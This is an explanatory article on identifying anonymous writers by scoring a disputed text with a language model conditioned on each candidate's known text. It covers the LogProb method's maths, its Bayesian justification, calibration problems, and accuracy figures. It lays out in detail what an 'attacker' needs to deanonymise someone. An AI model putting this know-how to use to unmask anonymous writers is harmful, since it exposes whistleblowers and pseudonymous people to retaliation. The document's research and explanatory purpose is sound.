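# Identifying anonymous writers by conditioning a language model on their known texts

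## What is this way of identifying a writer?

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text by examining the text itself. Literary scholars use it on unsigned books and forensic linguists on threatening letters. One recent method uses a general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, without training it on the possible authors' writing.

Suppose someone posts an anonymous film review, and an investigator knows that one of ten people wrote it. Each of the ten has signed one other review. The anonymous review is the disputed text, the ten people are the candidates, and the signed reviews are their known texts. The investigator gives a language model the first candidate's signed review followed by the disputed review, and records the probability the model assigns to the disputed review. The investigator repeats this for each candidate, then attributes the disputed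 review to the candidate whose signed review led to the highest probability.

*A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution* (Hu, Zheng and Huang, 2024) gives an example with two candidates. The disputed text reviews a documentary about the French lawyer Jacques Vergès. One candidate's known text is about a Tina Fey comedy, and the other's is about a film of the Watergate affair. The disputed review scores −958.41 when the model is conditioned on one of these texts and −964.51 when it is conditioned on the other. The method picks the candidate whose text gives the higher (less negative) score. Neither known text mentions Vergès, so the difference must come from something more general in the candidates' style or subject matter.

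### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A common word like "film" is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelt word tends to break into several, so "definitely" and "definately" reach the model as different sequences. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it will come next. After "I parked the", the token "car" gets a high probability and "quickly" a tiny one. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) recounts that Andrey Markov estimated such probabilities in 1913 by counting how often one token followed another in a long text. Today's models use a neural network instead of counts and can take thousands of earlier tokens into account.

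To score a text, the investigator feeds it into the model and looks up, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The model doesn't generate any text. If a three-token text gets 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the probability of the whole text is their product, 0.001. In practice, people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because the product for a longer text can be too small for a computer's standard number format. Here the natural logarithms are −0.69, −2.30 and −3.91, which sum to a log-probability of about −6.91 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A score of −958.41 nats corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 10<sup>416</sup>. The gap of 6.1 nats between the two candidates in the Vergès case means that the disputed review was about 450 times more probable after one candidate's known text than after the other's. Turning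 that ratio into odds about who wrote the review takes further assumptions.

Many papers report perplexity instead. *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models* (Huang, Murakami and Grieve, 2025) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The three-token example has a perplexity of 10, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options at every step. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. For a single disputed text and a single model, the two measures rank the candidates identically because the number of tokens is the same for every candidate.

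A model can only use text that fits in its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Hu and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried the more obvious approach of showing a chat model all ten candidates' texts together and asking who wrote the disputed one. The combined texts didn't fit in the context window of Llama-2-70B-Chat, an older model from Meta. The same model could do the task when they scored one candidate at a time, because each run then held only one known text and the disputed text. They call their procedure the LogProb method.

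### Base models and chat models

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that they have trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. If the prompt is "The worst thing about this film is", a base model will probably continue the sentence as a reviewer might, while an instruction-tuned model may respond with a question about which film the user means.

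Base models suit this purpose better than versions tuned to be assistants. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia and news stories published after the models came out. The tuned models predicted consistently worse, even on transcripts of conversations with chat assistants, and further training on the target texts did not bring them up to the base models' level. The tuned models concentrated probability on the sort of text that they themselves produce. On its own output, a tuned model gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models on theirs.

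That loss shows up in attribution. In Hu and colleagues' trials with ten candidates and one known film review from each, the base model Llama-2-7B picked the right reviewer 80% of the time and its chat version 68%. Each figure comes from 100 trials and has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so this gap could be partly due to chance. But the base model did better in all eight of their comparisons of this kind, which covered four pairs of models and two collections of text.

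### Why good prediction involves the author

A language model's training text comes from millions of people, but most documents in it have one author, whose peculiarities run throughout. If the first paragraph has "colour" and "theatre", the fifth will probably have British spellings too. Someone who has left the apostrophe out of "don't" twice will probably do it again, and someone who has complained about a film's running time may return to the subject. Using these regularities improves the model's next-word predictions, so training pushes it to become sensitive to individual writers.

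Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a miniature version of this situation. The training data was an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each consisting of ten statements by a single author. The first type of author believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both. No article was labelled with its author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text, then used its internal state at the fifth token of new articles to identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. The internal state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set it to the average for the first type, 89% of the output fitted that type's beliefs.

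Andreas also describes an earlier experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without giving it the star ratings. A single unit in the network still distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy.

It is a big step from three types of author with different beliefs to ten real people who all write about films, but it is plausible because real people differ in many small ways at once. Forensic linguists call a person's own version of a language an idiolect. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, explains that an idiolect is distinctive because of its combinations of choices, each of which may be ordinary. In the Unabomber case, twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked an anonymous manifesto to the writings of Ted Kaczynski.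 Many people use any one of those expressions. A model that scores every token in its context can add up many such weak clues, including ones that no linguist would have thought to list.

Huang, Murakami and Grieve scored a blog post with models fitted to two bloggers, one of whom wrote it. Most words in the post were about equally predictable under both models. The words "refuses" and "painfully", and "CARE" in capitals, counted in favour of the true author, while "crappy" counted in favour of the other. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, sort the features that analysts have traditionally used into classes such as word choice, sentence structure, text organisation and specialist vocabulary. A log-probability combines all of these into one number, so a candidate who reviews only horror films will score well on an anonymous horror review partly because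 the subject matches.

### Why text in the input helps without training

The model in this method is frozen, meaning that its internal numbers stay as the developer left them. It can still adapt to a particular writer because each prediction depends on the tokens before it. Conditioning means putting text into the input to change the predictions for what follows. In-context learning is the wider ability to pick up a pattern or task from the input alone. For example, suppose a reviewer types "i" for "I". With no text before the disputed review, the model gives the first lower-case "i" a somewhat low probability, which lowers the probability of the whole text. The reduction is much smaller if the review follows a page where the same thing has happened six times.

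One explanation comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021). Training documents are coherent over long stretches, so to predict the later parts, a model has to infer what the whole document has in common, which the paper treats as a hidden "concept". When a user later supplies several examples in the input, the model infers what they share in the same way. On this account, a known text and a disputed text by the same person are like two parts of one document, so the first helps the model predict the second. If different people wrote them, the known text helps less, or even makes the prediction worse.

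Their proof covers an idealised setting in which the training text comes from a mixture of simple statistical processes, and nobody has shown that real authors behave like such processes. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work that drops some of the restrictive assumptions and bounds the error due to limited context by log(*N*)/τ, where *N* is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the context. If something similar holds for writers, doubling the known text would halve the bound, while doubling the number of possible kinds of writer would raise it only slightly. Xie and colleagues' experiments also give reason for caution, because the order of the examples affected the results and the model sometimes did better with no examples than with a few.

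### Three versions of the question

The case of the ten reviewers is an example of closed-set attribution, in which one of the candidates is certain to be the author. In open-set attribution, the author may be someone else, such as an eleventh person who had access to the account. Verification means determining whether two texts, or a text and one candidate's writing, have the same author. For example, an editor might suspect that a film's director wrote an anonymous review praising it.

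Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) point out in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* that a closed-set decision only compares scores for the same disputed text and picks the highest. The other two tasks need a cut-off that works across disputed texts, but raw scores shift with a text's length, topic and genre. An investigator who treats an open-set case as a closed one will always get a name, even if the author was not on the list.

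### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a list of candidates, such as the colleagues who had access to a leaked memo or the regular members of a small forum. The attacker also needs, for each candidate, at least one text that they can be confident the candidate wrote. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used only one review or blog post per person.

The third is a model that reports probabilities for text the attacker supplies. A chat service that returns only written answers will not do, however capable the model behind it. Models with downloadable weights meet the requirement, because whoever runs one can read off its probabilities directly. Hu and colleagues used Meta's Llama models in this way, and for comparison put the question in words to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The computation is modest, at one pass through the model per candidate. The attacker needs no collection of labelled writing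 to train on and no knowledge of linguistics. (A model may also recognise a widely published writer from its training data, with no known text in the input at all, but that is a separate route to a name.)

### Where the method comes from

This reasoning is much older than language models. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, studied twelve of the *Federalist* papers, essays of 1787–88 supporting the United States Constitution, whose authorship was disputed between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. They estimated how often each man used common words and calculated whose habits made the counts in a disputed paper more probable. In a simplified example of theirs, four uses of "also" in 2,000 words have a probability of 0.0153 at Madison's rate and 0.00158 at Hamilton's, so the odds favor Madison by about 10 to 1. If the words are independent, the logarithms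 of such odds can be added across words. They avoided words like "war", whose frequency depends on the subject, and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve papers, with adjusted odds of 80 to 1 in the weakest case. Later researchers replaced the word counts with language models, one for each author. *Authorship identification using ensemble learning* describes early versions that predicted single characters and worked in English, Greek and Chinese. Ge, Sun and Smith (2016), in *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model*, trained small neural networks on course lecturers and compared their perplexities. Huang, Murakami and Grieve did the same for bloggers, journalists and film reviewers with copies of GPT-2. The LogProb method of 2024 uses one frozen model for all the candidates and puts the known text in its input instead of training on it. In 2025, Miralles-González and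 colleagues added a neutral paraphrase of the disputed text to the input, so that the paraphrase would supply the meaning and the known text would mainly supply the style.

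## How is the score computed, and why should it favour the true author?

The LogProb method uses a separate prompt for each candidate. Hu and colleagues put the candidate's known text first, then the line "Here is the text from the same author:", then the disputed text. With ten candidates, that line is false in at least nine of the prompts. This does no harm, because the aim is to estimate how probable the disputed text would be if the line were true.

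### The calculation

One forward pass (a single run of the frozen model) is enough for each prompt, whereas a chat model that writes out an answer needs a further pass for each token it writes. The investigator ignores the values for the known text and the linking line, and adds up the log-probabilities of the disputed text's tokens. If *u* is the disputed text, with tokens *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>s</sub>, and *k* is the known text with the linking line after it, the score is

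log P(*u* | *k*) = log P(*u*<sub>1</sub> | *k*) + log P(*u*<sub>2</sub> | *k*, *u*<sub>1</sub>) + … + log P(*u*<sub>s</sub> | *k*, *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>s−1</sub>)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each term depends on the known text and also on the part of the disputed text that has gone before.

The score must exclude the known text's own tokens. Otherwise, if one candidate's signed review has 50 words and another's has 300, the writer of the longer review would be penalised an extra 750 nats, at about three nats a word. That is far more than any difference due to authorship.

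The last step is a softmax, which turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The investigator subtracts the highest score from every score, raises *e* to the power of each result, and divides each of these values by their total. Scores of −100, −102 and −105 become about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The softmax doesn't change the candidates' order, so an investigator who only wants to identify the top candidate can skip it.

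In 100 trials with ten film reviewers, Hu and colleagues named the right one 85% of the time with the linking line and 70% without it. Longer instructions, such as one listing punctuation, sarcasm and misspellings as things to consider, gave no clear improvement, with accuracy between 83% and 87%. Accuracy probably drops without the line because consecutive reviews on a web page usually come from different people. The model is then less likely to carry one reviewer's habits over to the next review, so the known text has less effect. A perfectly consistent predictor might still rank the candidates in the same order, with smaller gaps between them, but a real model's errors can easily change the order when the gaps are small.

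### From Bayes' rule to the score

Hu and colleagues justify the score with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For candidate *a*<sub>i</sub> and disputed text *u*, it reads

P(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *u*) = P(*u* | *a*<sub>i</sub>) P(*a*<sub>i</sub>) / P(*u*)

The prior, P(*a*<sub>i</sub>), is the probability that the candidate is the author, judged before anyone examines the text. Hu and colleagues make the priors equal, and P(*u*) is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on P(*u* | *a*<sub>i</sub>), the probability that this person would produce this text. The investigator has only the candidate's known text *k*<sub>i</sub> and needs two assumptions to estimate P(*u* | *a*<sub>i</sub>) from it.

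One assumption is that each author has a single probability distribution over texts and that everything the author writes is an independent draw from it. If so, once the author's identity is fixed, reading one of their texts is no further help in predicting another. It follows that

P(*u* | *k*<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> P(*u* | *a*<sub>j</sub>) P(*a*<sub>j</sub> | *k*<sub>i</sub>)

The sum treats the known text as if it were unsigned. It averages the probability that each possible author of the known text would write the disputed text, giving more weight to the more likely authors.

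The other assumption, which Hu and colleagues call "sufficient training set", is that the known texts identify their author with certainty. P(*a*<sub>j</sub> | *k*<sub>i</sub>) is then 1 for the candidate who wrote *k*<sub>i</sub> and 0 for everyone else. The terms for the other candidates are therefore 0, and P(*u* | *k*<sub>i</sub>) equals P(*u* | *a*<sub>i</sub>), the quantity in Bayes' rule. The language model's probability for the disputed text, given the prompt, is the estimate of this quantity.

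The independence assumption fails whenever two texts share something besides their author. Suppose a blogger writes two posts in one week about a knee operation. The first post makes "surgeon" and "crutches" more probable in the second than the blogger's general habits would. This helps identify the blogger as the author of the second post. But another candidate who has written about their own knee operation would get a similar increase in score, and a true author whose only known text is a letter about taxes would get none. Each score therefore partly reflects how well the circumstances of the two texts match, which can favour either the true author or another candidate.

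The idea that the known texts settle the matter is plainly unrealistic for a single film review. Say the disputed text is 100 times as probable coming from Ann as from Ben. Ann's known text is short and leaves a 20% chance that its writer is a Ben-like person, and Ben's leaves a 20% chance of an Ann-like one. Ann's score is then proportional to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1 = 80.2, and Ben's to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8. Ann still comes first, but the ratio has shrunk from 100 to 3.9. The order can go wrong too, if a known text is untypical of its author. A reviewer who is nearly always facetious may have signed one solemn review, and a facetious disputed text would then score badly on the evidence of it. (The real situation is also messier than the sum suggests. The model has no list of candidates, so any leftover weight goes to all the kinds of writer in its training data.)

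### Conditional gain and pointwise mutual information

The score on its own mixes two things, how predictable the disputed text is in general and how much the known text helps. The conditional gain isolates the help:

gain = log P(*u* | *k*) − log P(*u*)

The score has the same form as pointwise mutual information, a standard quantity in information theory that measures how much one outcome raises the probability of another. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) gives an example from word association. People who see the word "shove" answer "push" with probability 0.94, while "push" makes up 0.0005 of answers overall. The pointwise mutual information is the natural logarithm of 0.94 / 0.0005, which is 7.54 nats. In authorship attribution, the known text takes the place of "shove" and the disputed text takes the place of "push".

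The gain is an estimate of the mutual information, because both probabilities come from a model rather than the true frequencies of texts. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) calls the model-based version pointwise cross-mutual information. The paper uses it to measure how much context helps a translation system predict a sentence, or a single word in it, and notes that it can apply to any conditional language modelling problem. An investigator could use the word-level version to see which words in a disputed text a candidate's known writing helped the model predict.

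When all the candidates are scored on the same disputed text, log P(*u*) is the same for each of them and cancels when their gains are compared. In the Vergès example, the two scores were −958.41 and −964.51 nats. If the disputed review had scored, say, −980 with no known text, the gains would be 21.59 and 15.49. They differ by 6.10 nats, as the raw scores do, and would with any other baseline. LogProb can therefore skip the extra run without a known text.

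The cancellation stops working when the disputed texts differ. Suppose an investigator wants to know which of two anonymous texts a single candidate is more likely to have written. Adding the candidate's known text to the input raises the score of a 40-word comment from −125 to −120 nats and that of a 320-word review from −962 to −960. The comment's raw score is 840 nats higher, almost entirely because the comment is shorter. The gains of 5 and 2 nats are more appropriate to compare, so Miralles-González and colleagues subtract the score computed without a known text, although the result still varies with length.

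Mutual information also gives a second way to derive the softmax, with weaker assumptions about the known texts. Woodrow and Piech restate a result from contrastive learning, a way of training networks to tell true pairs from false ones. If an item's true partner is placed among several distractors drawn independently of the item, the probability that each option is the partner is given by a softmax over pointwise mutual information. They do not discuss authorship, but the formula also applies when the item is the disputed text and the options are the candidates' known texts. Log P(*u*) then cancels, leaving the LogProb softmax.

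The argument holds even if a known text is not enough to identify its writer. In the example of Ann and Ben, 3.9 to 1 is the right answer for someone who has only those two short texts. The argument does require correct probabilities for a second text by the same writer, which are hard for a language model to produce. It also requires the other candidates' known texts to be unrelated to the disputed one. That condition fails if, for example, the candidates are ten colleagues who have all been writing about the same merger.

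### Why 446 to 1 is not a trustworthy probability

The gap of 6.10 nats in the Vergès example is a ratio of about 446 to 1. With two candidates and equal priors, the softmax gives the higher-scoring candidate a probability of 99.8%. Other evidence changes the answer even if the ratio is right. If the two candidates' movements made the lower-scoring candidate 20 times as likely to have written the review, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one would fall to about 22 to 1.

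The ratio itself may be unreliable. The disputed review has about 320 words, so a gap of 6.10 nats comes to 0.019 nats per word. On average, each word was only about 2% more probable after one known text than after the other. An error of 2% per word in the model's probabilities, always in the same candidate's favour, could produce the whole gap.

Errors of this kind do build up, because the words in a text are not independent pieces of evidence. Mosteller and Wallace showed this with the *Federalist* papers by comparing a model in which an author uses a word at a constant rate with one in which the rate varies between essays. For one essay known to be by Hamilton, switching models changed the odds by a factor of 22,000. In one of Madison's essays, the word "according" was unusually frequent and alone contributed 9.52 nats under the constant-rate model, or nearly 14,000 to 1. Under the varying-rate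 model it contributed 2.48 nats, or about 12 to 1, because another use of a word is less surprising when the writer has already used it several times.

In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) describe the same problem in LambdaG, a recent method. LambdaG fits a simple word-sequence model to a candidate's writing and others to a mixture of people's writing, then adds up the log ratios for each token. A score of 4 should mean odds of 10,000 to 1, but many scores were between 50 and 100, and the highest was 3,321.84. The scores mostly had the right sign, positive for texts by the same author and negative otherwise, but read as odds, they were worse than no information at all on every collection of texts. Barlow and colleagues suspect that repeated habits are the cause, because each repetition counts as new evidence.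 They cite Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages while posing as his wife, Debbie. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, and he used even more. LambdaG would count each one as further evidence that Debbie wrote the messages.

One of their remedies divides the score by the square root of the number of tokens. If each of the 320 words in the Vergès review is treated as one token, this would cut the score from 6.10 nats to 0.34 and the odds to 1.4 to 1. That correction is probably far too strong for a large language model, which accounts for much more of the repetition. The disputed review spells the name "Vergès" once and then "Verges" four times. By the third or fourth "Verges", the missing accent is predictable from the review itself, whichever known text came first, so it adds little to either score. In principle, adding the log-probabilities of successive tokens does not assume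 that the tokens are independent. But a real model may underestimate how much one use of a habit predicts the next, in which case the score counts part of the same evidence again.

Shared subject matter also inflates the odds. One candidate's known text, about Watergate, mentions lawyers and a "defence case", and the disputed review is about a lawyer who defends notorious clients. Some of that candidate's score probably comes from this overlap, whether or not they wrote the review.

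The usual remedy is calibration, which means adjusting scores on cases with known answers until the stated probabilities match the results. When a calibrated method assigns a probability of 99.8%, it should be wrong about once in 500 cases. Mosteller and Wallace set aside 48 essays of known authorship for this purpose in one of their analyses. Hu and colleagues measured how often the true author ranked first, in the top two or in the top five, which tests the ranking but not the probabilities.

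### Does a language model do Bayesian inference?

Everything so far takes it for granted that a frozen model's probabilities respond to a known text roughly as Bayes' rule would have them respond. The main theoretical support is the hidden-concept account of in-context learning by Xie and Liang, with two co-authors. In it, an ideal predictor's output is an average over concepts:

P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

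Hu and colleagues' sum over authors has the same form, with a writer in place of a concept. The examples in the prompt determine the weights. If a concept fits the examples worse than the true one, its weight shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. For instance, if a wrong style of writing fits a known text worse by 0.02 nats per token, 300 tokens reduce its weight by a factor of *e*<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. Over the known text, the weight would thus gradually concentrate on one style, and the model would predict the disputed text in that style.

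The proof requires the concepts to differ by more than the error caused by joining unrelated examples, which arises because such joins are rare in ordinary documents. For authorship, this would mean that the difference between two writers, added up over a text, has to exceed the error caused by placing one review after another. The proof also requires the true concept to be among those that produced the training data. Hu and colleagues note a related weakness of their method, which is that a model may misjudge writers whose style was missing from its training data.

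Experiments give the account some support. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested models on private messages between two of the paper's authors, which could not have been in any training data. Given a series of messages labelled with the sender, Llama 2 models predicted the sender of the next one better than chance and improved with more examples. This is a different task from LogProb, since the model predicts a label instead of the text, but the result shows that a frozen model can pick up the difference between two unfamiliar writers from its input. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) measured how uncertain several open models were as evidence accumulated in the prompt. For most models, uncertainty fell steadily, and for the best, Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed within 0.23 bits (0.16 nats) of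 the Bayesian value on average.

Other results count against a strict Bayesian reading. If an author's texts are independent draws, their order shouldn't affect a Bayesian predictor's forecasts. Its forecast for a later item also shouldn't change, on average, after it fills in the items before it with its own guesses, because guesses contain no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the second requirement on artificial data such as random yes-or-no outcomes. Llama 2, Mistral and GPT models violated it in some settings, and their forecasts drifted over longer sequences. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, object that such tasks are unlike ordinary use. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers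 and then settled. Neither experiment involved predicting a page of prose, so it's hard to say which finding is closer to the case of one film review followed by another.

Kossen and colleagues also found that when the labelling rule changed halfway through a prompt, the predictions leaned towards whichever rule came later. If the same holds for style, the last paragraph of a known text counts for more than the first, and the order of several known texts can affect the score. When they reversed the labels, so that "positive" meant negative, the models learned the new rule to some extent but remained less certain than with normal labels, even when examples filled the prompt. A known text may likewise fail to overcome a model's general expectations about how people write.

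More capable systems don't automatically solve this. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated probabilities from evidence in the prompt. They did far better when they could reason at length and run code, even closely approximating answers that have no exact formula. LogProb uses neither ability, because it takes the probabilities from a single pass.

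An attacker who only wants to know which candidate is most likely doesn't need the model to be fully Bayesian-consistent. An error that shifts every candidate's score equally cancels, just as log P(*u*) does, and one that multiplies all the gaps between scores by the same factor preserves the ranking. Errors that vary with the known text are more dangerous because they can change the ranking. For example, the model might give extra weight to the closing paragraph of a candidate's known text, which would inflate that candidate's score if the paragraph happened to resemble the disputed text.

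## How accurate is it among ten to fifty candidates?

Hu and colleagues published the first test of this method in November 2024. Using Llama-3-70B, a base model from Meta, they correctly named the author of a film review in 85 of 100 trials. Each trial had ten candidates and one known text from each, so random guessing would have been right about ten times.

### How the trials worked

The film reviews come from IMDb62, which Seroussi, Zukerman and Bohnert (2014) describe in *Authorship Attribution with Topic Models*. It has 1,000 reviews by each of 62 prolific users of the Internet Movie Database. The reviews average 349 words, according to *Leveraging Discourse Information Effectively for Authorship Attribution* (2017). Hu and colleagues also used the Blog corpus, which contains 678,161 posts by 19,320 people. Its compilers gathered the posts from blogger.com in August 2004 (Habib, Adewumi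 and colleagues, *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, 2026).

For each trial, Hu and colleagues drew a new group of ten people at random, so the results don't depend on one unusually easy or difficult group. They took one random text from each person as the known text, then picked one of the ten as the author and used a different text by that person as the disputed text. The table lists how often Llama-3-70B ranked the true author first, in the top two and in the top five, with the rate for random guessing in brackets.

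| Texts | Candidates | First | Top two | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10 | 85% (10%) | 93% (20%) | 98% (50%) |
| Blog posts | 10 | 82% (10%) | 88% (20%) | 95% (50%) |
| Film reviews | 50 | 76% (2%) | 84% (4%) | 87% (10%) |

With 100 trials, a result of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. Hu and colleagues' abstract gives 85% for both collections, and later papers, including those by Mikros and by Habib and colleagues, repeat it. The difference between 82% and 85% is well within the margin of error. The most precise figure Hu and colleagues report is 84%, from a separate run of 500 blog trials, with a standard error of 1.6 points.

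The standard errors don't account for the choice of these 62 film reviewers. Each of the hundred trials draws ten names from the same list, so each reviewer is a candidate in about 16 trials. The results therefore describe these 62 people fairly well, but another 62 might be easier or harder to tell apart.

Later results vary a great deal with the kind of text. Miralles-González and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using their OSST score, which adds a neutral paraphrase to the input. The model identified the author in 89% of cases in one set of fan fiction, 70% in another and only 21% in a set of corporate emails. The emails are noisy and very short. In the version that Seroussi and colleagues used, which has 72 candidates, the test texts average about 70 words.

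Other researchers identified authors from models' written answers instead of from probability scores. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used models to extract personal details from pseudonymous accounts, search for similar profiles and check the best matches. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no list of candidates or known texts. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference.

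### From ten candidates to fifty

Adding a candidate to the list can't raise accuracy, because the true author's score stays the same and the new candidate may beat it. But Hu and colleagues found a surprisingly small drop, from 85% among ten candidates to 76% among fifty. If every wrong candidate had the same independent chance of outscoring the true author, 85% accuracy among ten would imply a 1.8% chance for each, and accuracy among fifty would fall to about 41%.

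The likely reason is that the mistakes are concentrated in a minority of hard trials. If the true author's only known text is untypical of their writing, many other candidates may score higher, and the method will probably fail even with ten candidates. Hardly anyone will score higher if the text is typical, however long the list is. The results with fifty candidates fit this explanation, since the true author missed first place in 24 trials, and in 13 of those at least five other people scored higher.

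Hu and colleagues point out that the method can narrow a large pool to a few names. Cutting fifty people to five while keeping the true author 87% of the time would help an investigator who has other evidence, such as who had access to a document. But when the top-ranked name is wrong, the true author is among the other four less than half the time.

These figures can't be extended to hundreds of candidates. IMDb62 has only 62 authors, and Hu and colleagues did not report results for more than fifty bloggers. *Capturing Style in Author and Document Representation* (2024) calls attribution on IMDb62 "more or less solved" for systems that train on many texts by each reviewer, because there are so few authors.

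### Why one sentence matters so much

Without the line "Here is the text from the same author:", accuracy falls from 85% to 70%. That gap is 2.6 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred experiments.

The longer instructions all ended with this sentence and did about as well as the sentence alone. Two of them also told the model to ignore differences in topic. Adding to the sentence therefore made little difference, but the comparison did not test whether a different sentence would work as well.

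One explanation is that, without the linking sentence, the model puts most of its probability on a new review coming from a new person. Suppose, for example, that the disputed text is three times as probable in the true author's style as in an average reviewer's, and that the closest rival's style fits it no better than average. If the linking sentence makes the model treat shared authorship as certain, the true author leads by 1.1 nats (the logarithm of 3). If the model instead puts only a 10% chance on shared authorship without the sentence, the true author's advantage falls to a factor of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 = 1.2, a lead of 0.18 nats. An error of half a nat in the model's probabilities could then put the rival first, but it could not overturn a lead of 1.1 nats. Where the true author's style fits the text a thousand times better than average, the lead is still 4.6 nats without the sentence,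 which would explain why 70% of the trials still come out right.

The sentence also tells the model that one text has ended and another is starting. Without it, the model might treat the opening of the disputed text as the next paragraph of the known one. If the known text reviewed a Tina Fey comedy and the disputed text opened with a French lawyer, the model would assign that opening a very low probability, and the size of this penalty would depend on the topic of each candidate's known texts. A neutral line such as "Here is another text:" would help separate the two explanations, but Hu and colleagues did not include one.

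### Are some people easier to identify?

The 500 blog trials were designed to compare men and women. Accuracy was 86.3% for posts by women and 81.4% for posts by men. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. In another test, where all ten candidates were of the same gender, accuracy was 89% among women and 77% among men. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The two tests suggest that the women in this corpus are somewhat easier to identify. Hu and colleagues think the women's blogs have more distinctive personal styles. Longer posts or more varied subjects could have the same effect, and the researchers did not control for either.

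The evidence on age is weaker. Accuracy was 90% among bloggers aged 13 to 17, 84% at 18 to 34, 80% at 35 to 44 and 81% at 45 to 48. Hu and colleagues say that age significantly influences performance, but if the four groups were equally identifiable, differences this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. A test specifically for a decline with age gives stronger evidence, lowering that probability to about one in seventeen, but people tend to choose this sort of test after seeing the numbers.

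Film ratings made no clear difference to accuracy. It ranged from 82% for reviews that gave a film one or two stars out of ten to 90% for those that gave five or six, and chance would produce a spread like this about half the time. Since the reviews within each group had similar ratings, the method must be using more than the difference between reviewers who like most films and reviewers who don't.

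### Had the model already read the texts?

The reviews and blog posts had been online for more than a decade when Meta trained Llama 3, so some may have been in its training data. Hu and colleagues did not report checking for this. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) provides indirect evidence. GPT-4 received the openings of ten reviews from the training portion of a different IMDb collection and completed at least one word for word. It reproduced none of the ten from the test portion, and GPT-3.5 reproduced none from either.

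If the model has memorized the disputed text, its author is harder to identify. The method compares the scores that the text gets after each candidate's known writing, and memorization raises all of those scores. Suppose the model could reproduce an anonymous review from its first few words. Each later word would then have a probability close to 1, whichever candidate's writing came first, so all ten scores would be close to zero and the gaps between them would almost disappear.

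The model doesn't seem to have recited the Vergès review. The review's scores were about −960 nats over 320 words, so a typical word had a probability of around one in twenty.

Memorisation gives the true author an advantage only if that person's known text triggers it more strongly than the other candidates' texts do. This could happen if the known and disputed texts were on the same page in the training data. A blog's archive page, for instance, has many posts by one person in a row, and a model that had partly memorised it might assign a higher probability to a phrase from one post after reading another. A few remembered phrases could add several nats, as much as the whole gap in the Vergès case, without making the total score look suspicious. If a site lists all the reviews of one film together, another candidate's review of that film might trigger the memory instead, although two randomly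 drawn reviews will seldom be about the same film.

The model could also have been trained on the author's other writing without having seen the disputed text. Everyone in IMDb62 wrote at least 1,000 reviews, so the training data may well have included hundreds by the same person. A short known text might then be enough for the model to use what it had learned from the author's other reviews. It would not have this advantage with someone who had written very little online, so the 85% figure would be too high for them.

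The study by Desai and colleagues shows that a model's familiarity with an author can have a large effect. The text and authorship of the conference reviews it used were never public, so the model could not have memorized them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit, it identified the author of 2% of new comments from accounts with no other activity in that forum over the past year, and 69% from accounts with more than 500 posts there. The models in this study are far more capable than Llama 3 and were given no known text, so the effect in the 2024 trials may be much smaller.

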